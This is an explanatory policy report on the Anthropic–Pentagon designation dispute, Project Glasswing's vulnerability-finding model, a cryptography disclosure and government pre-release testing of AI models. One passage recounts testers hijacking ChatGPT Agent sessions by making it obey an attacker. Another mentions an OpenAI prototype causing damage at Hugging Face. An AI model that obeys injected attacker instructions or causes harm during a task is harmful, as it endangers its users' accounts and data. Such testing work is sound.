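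On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal led to the designation.

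The ultimatum supports the majority. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and made it depend on the contract term, so a private refusal would probably have had the same result. But the ultimatum also undermines the claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage, because signing a contract would not stop a saboteur. The designation makes more sense if the danger was the restriction itself, and only the 2018 law, as the majority broadly interprets it, covers that danger.

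Lin's finding of retaliation is stronger for the orders that only she reviewed. Worries about military operations cannot explain why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why defence contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had no chance to respond before the decision, because the Pentagon notified it promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. The law allows the response to come after the decision only if the need is urgent. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent need. The Pentagon's best defence is that it had no replacement ready on its classified networks and could not remove Claude at once, however worried it was.

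### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not apply to Anthropic. She considered the law's history to be about hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, so she did not address the free-speech question.

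A common rule of interpretation favours her view. When a list of specific acts ends in a general phrase, courts often read the phrase as covering only acts of the same kind. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, all of which a supplier would normally hide. The majority's best reply is that Congress used "maliciously" for only one item on the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Congress may have wanted a broader law in 2018, but it probably did not mean to include open disagreements over contract terms, which the Pentagon can already settle by buying from another supplier.

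Fifteen groups had filed briefs for Anthropic and one had filed for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, whose companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Trade groups also supported Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA represents technology companies, which have an interest in a narrow law.

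On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20. The designation remains in force.

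### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's argument starts from the principle that the military answers to elected leaders and that companies should not make military decisions. Anthropic accepts this principle, and Amodei conceded it in his February statement.

The claim that a ban on some lawful uses amounts to a veto is partly right. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on military systems, so it could not have stopped an operation under way. But a contractor that breaks its licence risks a lawsuit or the loss of its supply, and a cautious one might stop and ask. If the only way to get an exception was to telephone Anthropic, as Michael says, the company would have had a say in some operations. People also disagree about how much data collection counts as mass surveillance and how little human control makes a weapon autonomous, and nobody wants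 to settle those questions during a battle.

The Pentagon also argues that it cannot trust a supplier with strong moral views to deliver a neutral product. Lawfare reports that the government told Lin's court it feared "undisclosed guardrails" reflecting Anthropic's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. That is a reasonable fear about any AI company, because training is hard to inspect from outside. But the evidence that Anthropic would deceive a customer is very weak, because the company announced its limits, negotiated over them for months and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

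The Pentagon concludes from these premises that it had to exclude Anthropic. The premises support refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but they do not show that every agency had to stop using it. They justify labelling Anthropic a security risk only if a contract limit counts as manipulation.

In June a presidential memo took a milder approach to the danger Michael first described, that of sudden changes to a model. Constantin reports that the memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without prior government approval. The rule applies to every supplier, whatever its politics, but it would not make a supplier accept uses it objects to.

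### The case for an open limit

Anthropic argues first that, as in ordinary commerce, a seller can decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The argument is most persuasive when the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and it told the Pentagon that the model was not reliable enough to choose human targets.

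The argument is weaker when the limit depends on the company's view of policy. Whether existing surveillance law protects Americans well enough is for Congress and the courts to decide, and a company that answers the question through a contract does so without a vote. Anthropic could reply that Congress had not acted, and that no law obliges a company to help with everything legal. Both replies are fair, but they are better reasons for withholding the product from the military than for supplying it with conditions.

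Anthropic next argues that a restriction the buyer knows about is not sabotage. The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for about two years without recording any supply-chain concern. A disclosed restriction is also less dangerous than a secret one, because the buyer can plan around it. If disclosure brings the same penalty as tampering, a company with doubts about its product has a reason to keep quiet about them, which would leave the military worse informed.

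The last step is that punishment deters suppliers. Trade groups told Lin that customers had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Yet plenty of companies still signed classified-network agreements with the Pentagon in May, and they accepted "lawful operational use". So far, punishment seems to have made companies ask for fewer limits rather than stop bidding. But OpenAI got extra wording on domestic surveillance into its agreement in March, so the Pentagon was apparently willing to discuss limits with a supplier that had accepted its general principle.

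### If the Pentagon had let the contract end

The Pentagon could have declined to renew Anthropic's two-year agreement, or ended it early, and bought from someone else. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon instead relied on the "rarely used" 2018 law.

The Pentagon could have removed the alleged veto completely by no longer using Claude, since Anthropic has no say over operations that don't involve it. This need not have been slower than the designation, which allowed 180 days for removal. The Pentagon's main objection is that other contractors might still build Claude into what they sell to the military. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules can restrict subcontractors too. Her example is imperfect because it concerns companies that the government has suspended or debarred, a serious step with its own procedures. But the Justice Department's statements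 in court suggest that the Pentagon could more easily tell its contractors not to use Claude on a given system, without relying on the designation.

This comparison also weakens Anthropic's case. It had no right to a renewal, and the loss of a large customer would by itself discourage other companies from insisting on limits. The government's orders differ from the loss of a contract in the size and breadth of the penalty. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, while the company expected the orders to cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. Some companies could give up one contract over a principle, but far fewer could risk their business with every federal agency and military contractor.

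Not renewing the contract would therefore have given the Pentagon nearly everything its argument requires and left Anthropic little to complain about. The designation mainly added a warning to other companies. That warning may have been useful to a government that wanted the same clause in every contract, but both laws allow an exclusion only to reduce supply-chain risk.

### What it took to replace Claude

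Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. This was true for unclassified work, but Claude was the only model already running on the classified networks. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its own models. A larger group of suppliers signed agreements in May.

In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest should follow by the end of the month. The transition thus ran at least slightly past the department's own 180-day deadline. Some use reportedly continued in Maven, a military system that helps analysts sort intelligence and find targets. In October the Pentagon said its use of Claude had ended.

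A switch of about seven months is fairly quick for the Pentagon but slow for AI, where labs release new models every few months. The 90% figure is a poor guide to how hard the switch was, because an office that only summarises documents can change models much more easily than one that has spent a year building Claude into a targeting system. It also doesn't show whether the new models do the work as well as Claude did.

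The Pentagon would have been in a much stronger position in February if a second model had been running on the classified networks. Hegseth could have ended the contract without depriving analysts of a tool, and he would have had less reason to threaten to take the product by force. Dependence on one supplier made Anthropic's two conditions matter far more than they would have in a competitive market, and gave the Pentagon reason to treat a disagreement over terms as an emergency.

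Adding suppliers has solved only part of the problem, because one lab can still have a model that no other lab can match. In April, within weeks of the designations, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it. The government had told its agencies to do without Anthropic, but some needed the company's newest model to find flaws in their software.

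## Giving defenders of public infrastructure early access to powerful models

Federal agencies wanted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, weeks after the president had told them to stop using Anthropic's products, because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers would want it too, because they could use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's own developers don't know about, to break in before defenders found and repaired it. Anthropic therefore had to decide who should get the model first.

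### What the model found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

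In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. This matters because developers often put off fixing minor flaws, and one of these may complete a serious attack.

Anthropic was describing its own product, but the developers of all three programs have since repaired these flaws, which is better evidence than a test score. For many flaws not yet repaired, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

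### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with 11 partners. They were Apple, the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own code and open-source code. The partners agreed to share what they learned where they could. Participants use the model through Anthropic or a large cloud company, so they don't need a copy of the weights.

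Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. At about ten tokens per line, reading a million-line program once would cost about $250. A real search costs much more, because the model reads the same code repeatedly and writes out its reasoning, but is still cheap for a bank.

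The choice of partners makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, because a repair to Linux or a popular browser also protects hospitals and water companies outside Glasswing. But Anthropic, a private company, decided that JPMorganChase would get the model before a small bank in Iowa. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

Anthropic announced on June 2 that it would add about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, and that each had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Adding members equips more defenders but also creates more accounts that someone could steal. The real odds of theft are unknown, but if each organisation had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker use its account in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 5% with 50 members and 18% with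 200. A stolen account is less dangerous than stolen weights because Anthropic can close it.

OpenAI also has a programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber. In September it said that a later model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability. It planned to release Astra widely but to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Under Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic had kept the whole of Mythos Preview from the public, including abilities that had nothing to do with hacking.

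OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from a new model, but it works only if the filters that block dangerous requests are hard to get around. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In October it opened a larger programme, with three levels of access, that lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with fewer of these filters. Glasswing members are moving into the new programme.

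### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing. The order sets up a review of new models before release and directs officials to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and to start or expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools. Officials must also help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order defines a covered frontier model as one whose cyber ability crosses a classified threshold.

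The homeland security secretary had 30 days, until July 2, to issue binding directives for this work, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Trump signs AI cybersecurity executive order*. Such directives can compel civilian federal agencies to act but do not bind private hospitals, which can accept or decline help. A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, so the help must come from existing budgets unless Congress provides more.

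The Treasury had the same 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that chose to join. It would coordinate the search for software flaws. If 200 organisations use similar models to search the same open-source program, they will find many of the same flaws, and the volunteer who maintains it may get dozens of reports about each one. A clearinghouse could divide up the search, merge duplicate reports and report each flaw to the maintainer once.

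One reason to give the Treasury this job is that banks were among the first to worry about Mythos. About six weeks before the order, the heads of several big banks met Anthropic executives, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell at the White House to discuss the model, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. Community banks welcomed the order's promise of access. The Treasury has less to do with hospitals and water companies, so for them much depends on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps such operators.

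The order in the Federal Register (2026) requires the Treasury to consult CISA, the National Cyber Director and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's expertise is useful, but the agency also breaks into foreign systems, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help it do so. A company might hesitate to contribute to the list unless the rules specify who can see it and for what purpose. The list would also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

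On August 27, eight weeks after the deadlines had passed, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others warned that hospitals, water treatment plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Their open letter described "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell those defences, but their estimate is supported by the lag of about five months that Britain measured for open-weight models.

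### From a found flaw to a repaired one

Dealing with flaws soon became harder than finding them. In the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch what the models found. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the right developer privately and write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it.

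Suppose a small team receives 20 valid reports a month and can repair eight. After six months it has repaired 48 flaws and has 72 waiting. If a better model doubles the number of reports, the team still repairs 48 but has 192 waiting. The extra reports don't speed up repairs, but they do let the team choose more dangerous flaws to repair first.

Most of Anthropic's initial support was for running the model. It committed $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. These figures somewhat overstate the imbalance, because the credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices and partners can also use the model to write repairs. Even so, a volunteer who already has 72 reports waiting may need a paid colleague more than another scan.

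Publishing a repair can make users who are slow to install it less safe for a while. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that a model can turn a published repair into a working attack for about $1,000. Nobody had reported the OpenBSD flaw in 27 years, but attackers could learn from its repair where to look on any machine that hadn't installed it. A hospital that installs updates once a month could therefore be in more danger in the weeks after a repair is published than in the years before.

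Leaving flaws alone would not protect infrastructure for long, because attackers will soon have models that can find them. The concern is how quickly people install repairs. A water company with one technician may have to test each update on equipment that it cannot easily switch off. If 20 important updates arrive each month and the technician can handle five, the company will be 180 updates behind after a year, and an attacker may need only one of the unrepaired flaws.

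Direct access to Mythos would do little for such a company. It buys most of its software, so it usually can't see or change the code, and it has nobody to check the model's findings. It would benefit more from suppliers that install updates automatically, or from an outside team that handles its security. The order's promise of "tools and services" is therefore probably more useful to small operators than its promise of frontier models. State authorities and larger utilities that write some of their own software could make better use of the models.

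### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A weakness in cryptography is harder to repair than an ordinary bug. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the two main methods behind secure websites, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and the other method uses elliptic curves. If someone finds a shortcut, no single company can fix it with a patch, and everyone using that method has to move to a different one. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers, uses different mathematics, and many organisations were already moving to it.

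Anthropic had published earlier findings of this kind. In July 2026 its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither result affected a system in use, so publication put nobody at risk.

The later findings did affect methods in use, and the public learned about them in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the US government "promptly", but they are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged the operators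 of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On December 3 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it "new" and "valid" but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly described their part two days later, and the public first learned then that the labs had made their discoveries separately.

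The week was confusing partly because Anthropic had published unrelated research on November 30 describing a theoretical attack on two post-quantum methods, the kind the government was telling people to adopt. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the NSA had announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the two methods. But many people heard about both findings in the same week, and Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who tried to calm the public by saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained."

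*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the independent security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), collects experts' guesses about the missing details. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit curves without a quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

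Cryptographers call a curve "broken" if any attack on it is much faster than the best one they expected. The best previously known attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be more than 200 million times faster and would break the curve in this sense, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. The reports of a broken curve and the official reassurances could therefore both be true. Without the method, outsiders can't tell how many steps the real attack takes or whether a better model could reduce that number.

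### The NSA and the labs' research

The government may also have asked the labs to pause AI-powered research on cryptography. A Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had done so at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. If the new discovery prompted the October pause, the government knew about it at least a month before the public did.

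By December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI gives the Reuters account some indirect support. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They would have had little reason to cite it if nobody had suggested slowing down.

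Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency a first look at any important finding. The rules would also make it harder for commercial users to look for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would be a serious problem for the labs, which employ many foreign researchers. One source said some non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

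### Should one government hear first?

The best argument for telling the US government first is that somebody has to prepare the response before attackers learn of the problem. A researcher who finds an ordinary bug tells the software's developer, but no single developer is responsible for elliptic curves. The US government sets cryptographic standards that much of the world uses, protects its own secret networks and has classified channels to its allies. Telling every government at once would almost certainly have informed some that would use the weakness to spy.

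OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role on a podcast, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". He thinks the government should decide "who sees what when". That is easier to accept for a working attack on a common encryption method than for all code-breaking research.

The main objection is that the government has a conflict of interest. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, so it may benefit if the rest of the world keeps using a weak method for another year. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, which the labs say have always existed. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, but Soghoian considers the process biased. The NSA's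 urgent public advice is some evidence that exploiting the weakness is not its only aim, since it would otherwise have kept quiet.

People in other countries rely on the same cryptography as Americans but had no say in when they would hear about the problem. Britain learned of it through its close intelligence relationship with Washington, which most countries do not have. A delay could also expose secrets that must be kept for years, because anyone can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once an attack becomes practical.

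Secrecy may not last long either. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Another Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers kept working, the pause could have cut the American lead in this field by roughly two-thirds. A short delay to prepare defenders is easier to justify than an open-ended ban on looking for more weaknesses, because defenders need to know about those weaknesses too.

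Telling people that something is wrong without saying what also has a downside. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement of cryptography across the economy, without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the year 2000 computer bug. Whitehouse was calmer. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum protection, and people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Britain has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, several years after the two labs' own deadline. However, old control equipment at a power station may not update automatically, so its operator has to decide whether to replace it now or wait.

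That operator needs to know which methods are affected, but not how the attack works. Naming the methods would give attackers a hint, but Valsorda has already published a plausible guess based on the NSA's guidance. Keeping the names secret therefore probably confuses small utilities more than it hinders capable foreign labs. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, and having the standards institute NIST speak for the government instead of the NSA. NIST named no methods in its December 3 statement, but it promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

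## Government testing of models before release

Anthropic decided on its own that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. A government that wants a say in such decisions needs to know what a model can do before its release. Since 2024 the United States has relied on voluntary testing agreements with labs. Executive Order 14409 added a second process in June 2026, and the government has kept the details secret.

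### What CAISI's testers receive

The Commerce Department office behind the agreements has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

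The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Labs often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack, testers learn little about whether it could write one, and a thief with a copy of the weights could remove the refusals. Testers can also try to get past the safeguards in the version the lab plans to sell. They look mainly for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

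OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's staff had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They combined the flaws with a trick that made the model obey an attacker, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The May agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part. This matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where a good test question may itself be secret because it shows which step of the design is hardest.

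By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. The public has seen few of the results. CAISI and its British counterpart published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and CAISI later published several on Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI then stopped publishing, and in August Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

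The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April it hired a director who lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, NIST, has been acting director since.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a White House official who attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the office to gain influence and perhaps money. Outsiders will struggle to tell who is right as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

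### How the order's review works

Section 3 of the executive order sets up a separate review for models with advanced cyber abilities and gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to design it.

The first step is a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks. The agencies also have to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

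The director of the NSA then decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, and only requires the agencies to consult its parent organisation. The NSA probably understands cyberattacks better than any other part of the government. But it also breaks into foreign systems, so it could have its own uses for a model that crosses the threshold.

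The next step is voluntary. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The government must protect the lab's secrets in the meantime. The 30-day period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, if a lab planned to give a model to selected banks and software makers on March 31, the government could get access as early as March 1, and ordinary customers might get it in June or not at all.

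The order rules out using section 3 to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A lab could therefore release a covered model the day after the NSA's decision without breaking the order. This limit applies only to section 3, so the government kept its other powers, including export controls, which it applied to two Anthropic models the same month.

Breaking Defense (2026) notes that a lab cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The White House order supports most of that complaint. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no right that companies could enforce in court. But the NSA would usually need a lab's help to test an unreleased model,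 so its unrequested assessments probably concern models already on sale.

The review has two large gaps. It covers only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The 30-day access period also depends on a planned release. The OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for customers, so the period would never have begun.

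### From a 90-day draft to an unpublished framework

A May draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Your AI Reference (2026), a small news site that credits the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the White House withdrew the draft over concerns that it would make the United States less competitive with China. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the withdrawal to pressure from the industry's richest people. The explanations are compatible, since competition with China is the obvious argument for a tech executive to make to this president.

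Officials were already vetting models before the new process existed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July only after dealing with the government. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the experience "a very productive process". But Altman had just received permission to go ahead, or something close to it, and had little reason to criticise the officials who would see the company's next model. The article also quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, who saw "far too much confusion" in the White House's vetting.

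The administration had completed the framework by August but refused to publish it. Reuters reported in October that CAISI plays a role in it, which suggests that the framework is in use. Without the text, outsiders cannot check how long officials keep a model, which agencies see it or what happens if they find something alarming.

At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their commitments.

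### What a month costs

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough idea of how much progress a delay represents. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 30 days represent about 1.2 points (14 × 30/365). The 90 days in the May draft would have represented about 3.5 points.

Whether that is a lot depends on the size of the lead. Estimates from earlier in 2026 of the American or closed-model lead range from about three months over open-weight models in general to about eight months in CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain estimated the lead in cyber ability at about five months.

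| Lead over rivals | Worth on the index | Share used by 30 days | Share used by 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 33% | 99% |
| 5 months | 5.8 points | 20% | 59% |
| 8 months | 9.3 points | 12% | 37% |

If the shortest estimate of the lead is right, the 90-day draft would have used up almost all of it. The industry's objection to that draft is therefore understandable, but its objection to 30 days is weaker.

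These figures probably overstate the damage to the American lead. While the government examines a finished model, the lab can keep using it and training the next one, so only the model available to outsiders falls behind. If a lab releases every model 30 days late, the public stays about 1.2 points behind, however many models it releases. Some of that month also overlaps with the lab's own testing, so a lab that would have tested for three weeks anyway loses only nine days, or about a third of a point. A foreign lab that hopes to distil the new model also has to wait.

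Reviews have other drawbacks that the index does not measure. If two American labs are within a point of each other and only one agrees to a review, that lab may permanently lose customers. The order also makes defenders wait, because trusted partners get access only after the government's 30 days. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, so a month can matter a lot to the people who repair software. The government could avoid much of this delay by letting a few partners start at the same time as its own testers.

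The sum also leaves out the benefit of finding a danger before release. Suppose, for illustration, that a month's delay costs a lab and its customers $500 million, and that releasing a seriously unsafe model would cost the public $50 billion. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a release by more than one percentage point. People who disagree about the 30 days mostly disagree about how much the review lowers that chance, and the government has published no results from which to estimate it.

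### Can a large customer ask for volunteers?

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, has questioned whether the process is voluntary when the government is also a customer. A lab that may later want a Pentagon contract, a security clearance or approval to handle federal data may feel pressure to accept a review even if nobody threatens it. In February the government ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products after a disagreement over two contract terms, so other labs could see that it was willing to cut off a supplier over such a dispute.

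The labs' lawyers seem to take the framework seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for the 30 days, and warns that the voluntary framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

Still, the labs have their own reasons to take part. They get free testing from people with access to secret intelligence, and a lab that has shown its model to the government is better placed if something goes wrong later. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements almost a year before the Pentagon's $200 million awards. The best evidence that the process is voluntary would be a lab that refused a review and suffered no consequences, but government secrecy would probably hide such a case.

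### What needs to be secret

The test questions have to be secret because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and because a detailed list of the attacks the NSA worries about most would be useful to foreign spies.

These reasons do not justify hiding the procedure. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the government to classify the framework for working with developers. An examination board keeps next year's questions secret but publishes the syllabus, timetable and appeals process. The government could similarly publish how long a typical review takes, the rules on who may see a model and how many models it has covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American threshold with the European Union's public criteria.

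Secrecy also makes it hard to spot political favouritism. The NSA can change the threshold, and has to as models improve, but with the threshold hidden it could also change it to catch a company that the president dislikes. The president has publicly attacked Anthropic, so this worry is not just theoretical. Members of Congress with security clearances could check the decisions without revealing the questions, though the order does not provide for this.

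### Small companies and open models

Any review may be harder for small developers than for large labs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

For now the order affects few small companies, because they rarely train models near the frontier. But its threshold depends on a model's ability, and small companies are not exempt. A company with five staff could cross the threshold by training a strong open-weight model further on hacking tasks. The NSA would be right to worry about that model, but its makers may have nobody who can handle classified information and may not know the threshold exists.

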